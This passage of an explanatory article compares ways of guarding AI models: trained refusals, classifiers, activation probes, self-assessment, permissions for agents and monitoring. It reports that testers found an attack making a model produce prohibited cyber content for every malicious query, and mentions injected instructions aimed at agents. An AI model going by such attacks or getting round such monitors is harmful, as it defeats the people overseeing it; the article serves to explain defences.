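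Outside testers can also defeat a complete set of safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute found an attack that made GPT-5.5 produce prohibited cyber content for every malicious query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

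### Hosted models, open weights and agents

A company that hosts its own model has little reason to choose between built-in and external protection. It can use training for the broad range of ordinary harms, where a good reply often involves more than a yes or no, and add strict classifiers for the few harms severe enough to justify frequent testing. A probe that needs little compute can check all traffic, and slower checks can run afterwards. Anthropic now has Claude assess its own conversations after replying. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5 this catches 78% of the conversations flagged by a classifier that needs more compute, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This self-assessment doesn't block anything, and a model that misunderstood a request may well misjudge it again.

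If a model's weights are open, the only protection included in every copy is what was trained into the model, and fine-tuning can remove it. Training the model to refuse more robustly may still deter casual misuse, and businesses that serve an open model to customers can add their own classifiers.

The need for external limits is clearest for agents, because a program can enforce some permissions exactly. For example, it can deny access to a payment system however persuasive an injected instruction is. The model still needs training to avoid actions that the permissions allow but the user would not want. Monitoring is also more practical for agents than for chat, because their tasks can run longer. OpenAI runs classifiers on a model's activations at every token, passes concerns to automated investigators that use more compute, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. An alert could therefore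 interrupt a day-long task, although it would come too late to stop a model from writing a dangerous paragraph.
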